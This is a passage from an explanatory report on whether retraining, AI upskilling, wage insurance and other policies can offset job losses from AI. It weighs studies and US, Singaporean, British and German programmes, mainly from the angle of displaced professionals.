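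The estimates may also be too high. A gain of $1,470 a quarter is close to $9,000 a year in today's prices, while in randomised trials an offer of training raised earnings by only about $1,000 on average. That average includes people who never attended, but this is unlikely to explain the gap. Hyman and colleagues think selection is more random because caseworkers decide who enters training, but a good caseworker presumably chooses people who are likely to benefit. Trainees and their matches had earned similar amounts beforehand, which is reassuring, though they may still have differed in ambition or support at home.

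The study also judges 25% to 40% of occupations to be "AI retrainable", but this is weaker evidence for retraining than it sounds. An occupation qualifies if people who trained after leaving it moved, on average, to work that was both better paid and more exposed to AI than their matches' work. About 26% to 28% of individual trainees passed a similar test. If training made no difference, a trainee would have about a 50% chance of ending up in better-paid work than her match, and the same chance of ending up in more exposed work. If pay and exposure were also unrelated, about a quarter of trainees would pass by chance.

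Few of these trainees were professionals. They had earned about $40,000 a year on average, or roughly $60,000 in today's prices, and the common AI-exposed jobs were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Legal occupations ranked as the most retrainable, but paralegals were the largest group in that category. In Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?*, Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns against concluding from these trainees that everyone should take a training course.

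### People who went back to their old field

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, by Julian Jacobs of Google DeepMind and Jordan Canedy, reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. It covers over 23 million completed periods of help from the same system between 2017 and 2023, most of which included no training. Among people with the necessary records, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry.

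Jacobs and Canedy gave each trainee a score between −1 and 1, where zero means no change. Half of the score depends on pay and half on whether the new job involves fewer routine mental and manual tasks, the kind that computers and machines took over before generative AI. The average score was only 0.05. About 76% of trainees earned more than before, but only 39% moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks and 29% to work with fewer routine manual ones.

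Even the higher pay may have little to do with the courses. People often seek training just after their earnings fall, and many would have recovered without it. Suppose a shop worker who normally earns $6,000 a quarter loses her job and earns only $3,000 that quarter. She takes a course and then finds work at her old pay. Her earnings have doubled, although the course added nothing. Trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before they entered the programme, so Jacobs and Canedy expect much of their gain to be a rebound of this kind.

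The results could also be too favourable, because the score leaves out people who had no earnings afterwards. Occupations are known for only about 1% of the records, and these probably come from offices that keep better records and may run better programmes.

Apprenticeships and courses designed for a particular employer had the best results. About 71% of people in each had a positive score, compared with 58% of those who had no training. Apprentices were younger than other participants and more likely to have a job already, so the apprenticeship may not explain all of the difference.

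### Why the two studies disagree

Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who had no training, while most of Jacobs and Canedy's results, drawn from similar records, describe everyone who used the system. The finding that many people returned to their old field is therefore largely about people who got help finding a job rather than retraining. Trainees did change occupation. After their courses, 16% of those whose occupation is known were truck drivers and 5% were registered nurses.

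Jacobs and Canedy also measured automation differently, by how routine a job's tasks are rather than by how exposed the job is to AI. A cashier who becomes a forklift driver moves from one of the occupations most exposed to AI to one of the least exposed, but may do just as many routine manual tasks. A filing clerk who becomes a paralegal may escape routine work but end up in a job that AI can largely do. Jacobs and Canedy chose the older, routine-task measure because AI had hardly affected jobs before 2023. Their results are therefore better evidence of how well retraining helped workers adapt to computers and industrial machines than of how well it will help them adapt to AI.

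Jacobs and Canedy made one comparison like the New York Fed's. They matched about 64,500 trainees with similar people who had no training, and estimated that training lowered the score by 0.009. This could be consistent with a 14% rise in pay, because the score measures pay changes against the whole range of wages in the data. If wages ran from $100 to $20,000 a quarter, for example, a 14% rise would add only about 0.012 to the score, and a slight shift towards routine work could cancel it. The matching was also rough because many trainees shared a comparison person, and Jacobs and Canedy advise caution.

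Training may therefore raise the pay of people on modest incomes, at least when employers are short of staff. But it is doubtful whether the jobs they move into are safer.

### What a professional on $100,000 stands to lose

A degree does not seem to get people back into work any faster. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 65.3% of managers and professionals who had lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026, the same share as among production and transport workers. Of all the displaced workers who had moved from one full-time job to another, about 49% earned at least as much as before, down from 62% in the survey two years earlier. The survey is not limited to job losses caused by AI.

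For those who earn less, the loss can last for years. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, followed Washington State workers who had spent at least six years with one employer and lost their jobs around mass layoffs between 2008 and 2010. Five years later, these workers earned 16% less than similar workers who had kept their jobs.

Slightly more than half of the loss came from lower hourly pay, and the rest from shorter hours. Moving to an employer that paid everyone less explained only about a tenth of the loss. Lachowska and colleagues think workers lost earnings mainly because some of their skills were useful only in the old job, or because that job had suited them unusually well.

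*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) adds up the losses over 20 years, discounting later losses at 5% a year.

American men who were let go in mass layoffs after at least three years with their employer lost earnings equal to 1.4 years of their previous pay if national unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. On a salary of $100,000, that is $140,000 or $280,000. The table shows how much of this loss a professional would recover if training raised her pay by as much as it did in the studies and the gain lasted all 20 years.

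| Yearly gain from training | Value over 20 years | Share of a $140,000 loss | Share of a $280,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 (average offer in randomised trials) | $12,500 | 9% | 4% |
| $7,000 (Year Up) | $87,200 | 62% | 31% |
| $8,800 (New York Fed estimate, in today's prices) | $109,700 | 78% | 39% |

The last two rows are based on people who earned much less than $100,000. If training instead raised a professional's pay by 14%, as it did for the New York Fed's trainees, she would gain almost $12,000 a year on a new salary of $84,000. That is about three-quarters of what she had lost. No study has shown that a course raises pay by this much for people on such salaries.

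Losing a job to technology may reduce later earnings more than losing it for other reasons. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*, describes a Goldman Sachs study of more than 20,000 Americans. Over the ten years after losing a job to technology, people's real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Many had moved down into more routine work. People who took a vocational or technical course within three years gained about two points more wage growth over the decade, roughly a fifth of the gap with people who had never lost a job. They had chosen to enrol, so some of that gain may not be due to the courses.

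Graduates, young people and city dwellers lost about half as much as other workers displaced by technology. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* also gives reason for optimism about many professionals. Of the 37.1 million American workers in the most exposed quarter, it estimates that 26.5 million are in occupations whose members are better equipped than most to change jobs. But this is an estimate of their resources, and official re-employment figures so far show no such advantage for professionals.

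### Why changing profession is hard

A professional's licence is usually of little use outside her profession, so a lawyer who wants to become a nurse needs a nursing qualification. *Workforce in motion*, a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that roughly 85% of growing jobs require some credential. It projects that about 11 million American workers will need a new occupation over the next decade, and that only one in seven of them could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. These figures come from a model, and the 11 million could be anywhere from 6 to 16 million. We can also learn little from them about professionals in particular, because more than 70% of the declining jobs are in the lower-paid two-fifths of the workforce.

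Studying for a new profession also costs income. Suppose a 50-year-old analyst who used to earn $100,000 could take a job at $84,000 straight away. If she studies full-time for two years instead, she gives up $168,000, plus any fees. Even if her new profession then pays $100,000 from the start, she needs ten and a half years at the extra $16,000 to recover the lost income, by which time she is over 62. A 30-year-old would break even at 42. Part-time study would cost less income but take longer.

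The calculation makes retraining look better than it is, because newcomers rarely start on an experienced person's salary. An accountant with 20 years' practice knows her clients and which figures to distrust, but most of that knowledge won't help her as a trainee teacher. According to KTVZ, workers in the Goldman study who had spent less time in their old jobs fared better. That may be because they had less of this knowledge to lose.

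Older professionals may not find an employer even after retraining. In the official survey, 72.9% of displaced workers aged 25 to 54 had found work again, compared with 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. Some older people may be giving up work. The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early* reports on a model in which the share of older programmers leaving employment rose from 8.7% to 11.1% after ChatGPT's release, and that of accountants and auditors from 9.9% to 12.1%. The figures do not show how many were pushed out and how many were happy to retire.

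Choosing which profession to retrain for is also hard. Jacobs writes in *AI & the Retraining Challenge* that training providers have always struggled to predict which skills employers will want, and that AI makes this harder. A three-year course has to prepare people for what AI will be able to do when they graduate. Manual and caring jobs may be safer, but many pay far less. Jacobs cites research finding that about 40% of trainees in the federal system were preparing for low-wage support jobs, such as nursing assistant, and that the most common of these jobs paid less than $25,000 a year.

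Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade, shows how time spent retraining can reduce employment and earnings. In a 2012 evaluation that Jacobs describes, participants were less likely to be working in the first two years than similar people who had not taken part, and they still earned slightly less after four years. Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2026) notes that more recent studies are more favourable, but that the programme reached only a minority of the workers it was meant for.

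### Training people to use AI in their present job

AI upskilling avoids most of these obstacles because workers keep their profession, their licence and usually their income. It is also much quicker. Training can increase AI use, as Google's session for British women did. Danish workers used chatbots more where employers offered training, but those employers also provided a chatbot and encouraged workers to use it.

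The effects on output depend on what the training teaches. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 388 employees of a large American retailer, all of whom had the same AI tool. Those who had to work in pairs and follow a fixed procedure for using AI together produced far fewer documents, and worse ones, than people who could use the tool as they liked. Others learned to treat AI as a partner to think with, and their best documents were better than the best from people without this training. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools, but they reported the failure as well as the success.

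The partnership training may have helped only some people, since the improvement was at the top of the range. Participants also became more positive about AI, but Farach and colleagues doubt that the training caused this. The prompting lesson in the BCG trial also had mixed results, helping on some tasks but apparently lowering accuracy on another.

None of these trials measured whether training raised anyone's pay or helped them keep a job. The closest evidence comes from the Danish records, where using AI did not raise workers' earnings, even though many had employers who offered training. The recruiters' experiment suggests that a certificate or a line on a CV may still help an applicant get an interview.

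Training in AI can therefore help workers who would otherwise lose their jobs because they don't use it. It could save the job of an accountant whose employer would replace her with a colleague who works faster with AI, but not the job of one whose clients have started doing their own accounts with AI.

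## The policy dispute over retraining and its alternatives

Governments and companies often promote retraining and AI upskilling together as investment in "skills", although they address different kinds of job loss. The main new American programme of 2026 pays for short courses that lead to jobs such as welder or pharmacy technician, while technology companies mostly teach people to use AI. Critics argue that displaced workers need income and job openings more than further training.

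### Federal grants for short courses

Since July 2026, Americans have been able to use Pell grants for job training that lasts 8 to 15 weeks. These federal grants go to students with low and moderate incomes, who generally do not have to repay them. The largest grant is $1,260 for an eight-week course and $4,310 for a 14-week one (Hollingsworth, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*).

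These "Workforce Pell" grants pay for retraining. The first approved courses trained emergency medical technicians in Iowa and medical assistants in Indiana. By October, students at five Texas colleges could use the grants to train for jobs such as power-line worker, welder or pharmacy technician, according to *Texas students can use Workforce Pell for job training* (Dey, 2026).

Workforce Pell is growing slowly. Just before it opened, only 12 states had set out how colleges could apply, according to Nadworny (2026) in *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*. By late August, about two-thirds of states had done so.

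The Workforce Pell Grant rules are meant to exclude low-quality courses. At least 70% of students must finish, and at least 70% of those who finish must have a job in the second quarter after leaving (U.S. Department of Education, *Trump Administration Implements Workforce Pell Grant Provisions*, 2026). But a course could pass the job test without helping anyone find work. Jacobs (2025), in *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining*, notes that 70% of participants in the main federal workforce programmes had jobs at that point in 2023, but there was no comparison group to show how many would have found work anyway.

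A further rule limits fees to the amount by which graduates' median earnings exceed 150% of the poverty line. The 2025 poverty line for a single person is $15,650, so a course whose graduates earn a median of $25,000 could charge about $1,500. Many courses may face similarly low limits. Hollingsworth cites a study in which most people earned more after a short community college course, but many still earned less than $25,000 a year.

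Few displaced professionals will benefit from Workforce Pell grants. People with a bachelor's degree can get them, but people with a graduate degree cannot, which rules out most lawyers and doctors. Pell grants also typically go to families with incomes below about $50,000.

The older job centre system still provides most federal help for laid-off workers. In 2024, its main grants to states came to about $2.9 billion. If states had spent all of that on courses at the average cost of $13,000, they could have trained about 225,000 people. Congress was still considering the 2027 budget in mid-November 2026, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five spending bills.

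### Mid-career support in Singapore and AI courses in Britain

Singapore offers far more to people in mid-career. Under its SkillsFuture Level-Up Programme, citizens aged 40 and over received S$4,000 in 2024 to spend on selected courses. Those who study full-time can also claim half their previous pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for up to two years. A manager who gave up a job paying S$8,000 a month to study would get the maximum, so a year of study would cost her S$60,000 in lost income instead of S$96,000.

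The scheme does not require applicants to prove that they lost a job to AI or anything else. Enrolment figures cannot show whether it raises pay, but researchers could use the age limit to test this fairly, by comparing people just above 40 with people just below it.

Britain has put more emphasis on AI upskilling. In June 2025, the government and several technology companies set out to teach 7.5 million workers to use AI by 2030, and they later raised the target to 10 million. Because the target measures how many workers are taught, Britain could meet it even if the training saved no jobs.

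### RAISE US and company certificates

The largest recent private effort in the United States is RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo founded with Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana. It started in June 2026 with more than $500 million and is working first with Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). It mainly offers retraining, as it plans to connect schools more closely with employers and help workers move into new careers. It is also looking at corporate tax changes that would encourage companies to keep people employed.

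At $13,000 a place, $500 million would train about 38,000 people. Raimondo does not expect the organisation to retrain the country by itself. She told Boak she has little hope of bold action from Congress in the next few years, and wants states to test ideas that Congress can adopt later. The project's value therefore depends on whether it runs proper trials. The economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty are on its advisory board, which is encouraging, but the project is too new to have results.

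Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation. AI companies benefit if the public believes that training can repair the damage their products do to jobs, so outside researchers should run the evaluations.

OpenAI also offers training. In September 2025, it announced certificates in AI skills and a goal of certifying 10 million Americans by 2030. This is AI upskilling, open to people whose jobs are not at risk. The certificates may teach something useful, but in the recruiters' experiment, certificates generally helped applicants little more than simply stating that they had AI skills.

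### The case for more training

Training has support from Democrats and Republicans, which is rare for policies that cost this much. It can also start quickly because community colleges and job centres already exist, whereas a new kind of insurance would need a law, a budget and an agency to run it.

Raimondo adds a political argument. She warns of unemployment high enough to "destabilize our country and our democracy". In Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, she predicts that people will riot and demand a stop to AI if it creates a few trillionaires while unemployment soars. On this view, the country needs to give people a way back into work to keep the benefits of AI.

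Supporters can also point to programmes that have worked in randomised trials, such as Year Up and Project QUEST. But both last much longer than the courses Workforce Pell funds, which run for less than 15 weeks. Like those programmes, Workforce Pell courses must meet employers' needs, and each state's governor must confirm that they do. It is not known whether that is enough without Year Up's internships or Project QUEST's personal support.

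### Critics of retraining

Jacobs doubts there will be enough good jobs to retrain for. Technology can reduce the number of skilled, middle-income jobs even when total employment recovers, and a training programme may then only change who gets the remaining ones. He argues that this applies even to sector programmes, which have had excellent results.

He also argues that retraining makes workers pay for technological change. Hollingsworth interviewed a North Carolina bartender who halved her working hours to take an eight-week nursing assistant course with a $255 registration fee. She probably lost much more in wages than she paid for registration. People with no savings may be unable to take that risk even when the course is free.

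Paying people while they study, as Singapore does, would answer much of this second objection. Senator Ron Wyden is working on a bill to provide income support to workers who retrain after AI displaces them, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn’t Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. But such support would not resolve Jacobs's doubt about whether the jobs will exist.

Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, is harsher. In *What if AI retraining is just a comforting lie?*, she worries that politicians will use the promise of "reskilling" to make mass unemployment acceptable and then blame those who fail to find work. She is right that much of the advice is vague. One consulting firm recommends "AI fluency", creativity, emotional intelligence and critical thinking, which she calls a list of desirable traits rather than a plan for someone who has been laid off. The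 advice to "learn to code" also looks worse now that programming is among the occupations most exposed to AI.

Thorbecke quotes Molly Kinder of Brookings, who calls retraining policy "one of the worst-performing categories of labor market intervention." That is too sweeping, given the results of the best sector programmes. The criticism is stronger for professionals, because no trial has shown that a retraining course restores a high salary.

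She would rather see public money raise pay in care work and education, where customers may still want a person. Applications from laid-off programmers will not raise wages there and are more likely to lower them, since extra applicants make it easier for employers to fill posts at the existing pay. The government could prevent this by paying for more posts at better wages, but then it would be creating the jobs as well as training people for them.

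Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute object to government help more generally. In *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, they argue that training programmes and income support have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. Benefits that stop when someone finds work do weaken the incentive to take a job, but this objection applies much less to payments that begin only once a person is working again.

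### Acting now or waiting for clearer evidence

Some proposals would delay expensive measures until AI has clearly displaced many people. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* recommends collecting frequent data on AI use and job changes, and planning how an assistance programme could expand if necessary. Anthropic has published a tiered framework in which the government would judge whether disruption had become serious enough for the next set of measures. For a scenario with lower unemployment, the company supports training grants, wage insurance and easier occupational licensing, according to The Job's *Economic Stabilizers*.

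Waiting avoids spending billions on a problem that may turn out to be small, but the damage may be hard to see. The employment surveys used so far could miss a loss of 2% of jobs in exposed occupations, and hiring fewer beginners barely changes an occupation's total employment. A government that waited for a clear rise in unemployment could respond several years late, and training programmes then need more years to build relationships with employers.

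In November 2026, the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research organisation, argued in *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* that uncertainty about AI is no excuse for failing to help workers now. This argument is most convincing for measures that would be useful even if AI displaced few workers. Better unemployment benefits, for example, also help people whose employer went bankrupt. A large programme to retrain accountants as nurses would be much harder to justify before accountants had started losing their jobs.

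Others accept that the government should act but want it to focus on certain workers. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues for targeted policy because AI will affect occupations unevenly. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 6.1 million Americans in highly exposed jobs would find it especially hard to move to other work because they have limited savings, few local opportunities or narrow skills, or are close to retirement. Most do clerical or administrative work, and 86% are women.

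Targeting makes sense when money is short, and the $500 million that RAISE US has would come to about $82 for each of those 6.1 million people. But targeting would leave out most professionals, who can lose more income than a clerk even if they have more savings.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker accepts a lower-paid job. It gives her a reason to take the job soon, whereas ordinary unemployment benefit stops when she starts work.

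The United States has tried wage insurance for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which stopped taking on new groups of workers in 2022, people aged 50 or over could receive half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years. They could get no more than $10,000 in total, and nothing if the new job paid over $50,000 a year. The table applies these rules to three workers over 50.

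| Old salary | New salary | Pay lost over two years | Payment under the trade programme | Payment of half the loss, without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $90,000 | $48,000 | $84,000 | $10,000 | $42,000 |
| $100,000 | $84,000 | $32,000 | $0 | $16,000 |

The programme worked reasonably well for the people it was designed for. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just old enough to qualify with others slightly too young. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimate that the programme paid for itself, because people who were working paid taxes and claimed fewer other benefits.

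Results were less encouraging in a Canadian randomised trial in the 1990s, which offered displaced workers 75% of their lost earnings for up to two years if they found a full-time job quickly. The offer raised full-time employment only slightly. Wage insurance may do more for older workers than for displaced workers in general, since older workers tend to search for longer without it.

The old American limits make wage insurance almost worthless to a professional. Even without them, an analyst whose salary fell from $100,000 to $84,000 would get $16,000 over two years, about a ninth of the $140,000 she could expect to lose over two decades. But unlike a course, wage insurance takes none of her time. A 58-year-old who will retire before a new qualification pays off may do better with the insurance payments and a job she can already do.

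Wage insurance could lead people to accept work that wastes their skills, and employers could offer less if they knew the government would cover half of any pay cut. It also doesn't help people who can't find a job, so Jacobs's question about whether enough jobs will exist applies to wage insurance as much as to retraining.

### Insurance against losing work to AI

Several newer proposals would insure workers through the whole period between jobs. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents such insurance as an affordable way to protect workers from AI disruption. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* proposes "AI Displacement Insurance", which would combine a stable income with help retraining.

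Whether insurance is affordable depends mostly on how many people claim at once. If a scheme paid each displaced worker $16,000, as in the last row of the table, a million claims a year would cost $16 billion, or about $100 for each of the roughly 160 million Americans in work. Ten million claims would raise that to about $1,000. Fire insurance is cheap because houses rarely burn down together, but a new AI model could displace people in many firms in the same year. The government would need to build up reserves or be ready to borrow.

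A scheme limited to AI would also have to decide whose job AI had taken. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, groups of workers had to apply and show that trade had caused their layoffs, and the programme failed to reach many of the people it was meant for. Showing that AI had caused a layoff would be harder still. An accountant may lose her job because a client now does his own accounts with AI, because a rival firm uses it to charge less, or because her employer wanted to cut costs anyway. Companies could also blame AI if that got their former staff more money, or deny its role if layoffs caused by AI carried an extra tax.

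The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* proposes stronger support for people who lose a job for any reason, so nobody would have to prove what caused a layoff. This support would cost more because it would cover more people.

Unemployment insurance already works on that basis, although it gives professionals little. If a state paid half of previous earnings, up to $500 a week for at most 26 weeks, an analyst who had earned $100,000 a year (about $1,920 a week) would receive roughly a quarter of her old pay, up to a total of $13,000. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that the system was never designed for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. Most freelancers get nothing from it, though freelance translators and writers were among the first to lose work to AI. Some economists want states to create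 similar benefits for contractors.

Losing health insurance can cost a professional even more. The economist Kathryn Anne Edwards (2026) considers this loss the main obstacle to any policy for long-term unemployment in the United States. Someone who keeps an employer's policy after leaving must also pay the share that the employer used to pay. A family policy cost about $27,000 on average in 2025, so for an analyst out of work for a year, $13,000 of benefits could cover only about half of the premium.

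In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes that unions run a more generous system of unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions in several northern European countries already administer unemployment insurance. He also wants the system to bring workers into contact with unions, which could then bargain over how employers introduce AI. Screenwriters won protection through union bargaining, but few American accountants or programmers belong to a union, so most of them would need years to gain the same bargaining power.

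### Sharing the remaining hours

A government can also pay employers to keep staff they would otherwise dismiss. Under Germany's short-time work scheme, *Kurzarbeit*, a firm short of work cuts its employees' hours, and the state replaces 60% of the net pay they lose, or 67% for parents. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* credits the scheme with helping Germany avoid rising unemployment during the 2008 financial crisis.

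In the hypothetical office of ten analysts, where AI has left work for only eight, the manager could dismiss two people or have all ten work 80% of their old hours. On short-time work, each analyst would keep 80% of her old pay and receive another 12% from the state, for a total of 92%, and nobody would need to find a new job.

In 2008, German firms expected customers to return, and they did. If AI does the work permanently, the ten analysts will still have only eight people's work to do when the subsidy ends. Extending the subsidy indefinitely would keep people in an occupation that has too many workers. The scheme is therefore most useful as a temporary measure, for example while firms see whether lower prices bring in new clients, or while some of the analysts study for another job.

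Since 2024, Germany has offered employees in companies that are changing their business 60% or 67% of the net pay they lose while training for a different role with the same employer. This suits professionals better than most retraining because they keep their employer and have a job waiting, but it depends on the company having other work for them.

If private employers do not have enough work, the government could employ people directly. Greg Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, has called for a mass employment programme funded by a tax on AI, because he thinks unemployment could reach Great Depression levels. Edwards suggests a smaller version in which unemployed people could choose public employment instead of benefits, starting with an expansion of the national service programme AmeriCorps. These jobs would give people an income and something to put on a CV, but they are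 unlikely to match a lawyer's salary or use much of her training. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the case for Casar's programme depends on his forecast.

### Which remedy fits which kind of job loss

| Remedy | A colleague who uses AI takes the work | The occupation needs fewer people | Employers stop hiring beginners |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI upskilling | Helps most here | Helps some keep their jobs at others' expense | Helps one applicant beat another |
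| Retraining | Usually unnecessary | Helps if other jobs are open and enough working years remain | Helps if it includes work experience |
| Wage insurance | Helps after a job loss | Helps people who find lower-paid work | Does not help people with no previous pay |
| Short-time work | Does not address the cause | Buys time | May leave even fewer openings |

If a worker is losing out because she does not use AI, training her is cheap and her employer has good reason to pay for it. There is little need for a large government programme, except perhaps for freelancers and people whose employers offer no AI tools. A professional who refuses to use AI on principle needs an exemption or different clients, since a course would not change her mind.

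For workers in a shrinking occupation, the value of retraining depends heavily on age. An analyst who retrains at 30 has decades to benefit, but at 50 she might only just break even before retirement and would probably be better off with wage insurance. Easier licensing would help at either age by speeding up entry into a new profession, although people already in that profession would face more competition.

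Most alternatives to retraining do nothing for young people who have yet to find a first job, the group that has suffered the clearest losses so far. Wage insurance compensates workers for a fall in salary, and these young people have no previous salary. Equitable Growth includes new entrants among the job seekers who need support but lack access to unemployment insurance. Short-time work could even harm them, because a firm that keeps all its staff has fewer vacancies.

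Beginners mainly lack experience, and Year Up's internships are a tested way of providing it. The government could also pay firms for each beginner they hire. In the payroll data, young people held 89 jobs in exposed occupations when they might have held 110. If a subsidy of $10,000 per beginner brought back ten of the missing 21 jobs, firms would claim it for all 99, and the government would spend $990,000, or $99,000 for each additional job. Paying only for hires above last year's number would be cheaper, but a growing firm would still collect money for people it already planned to hire.
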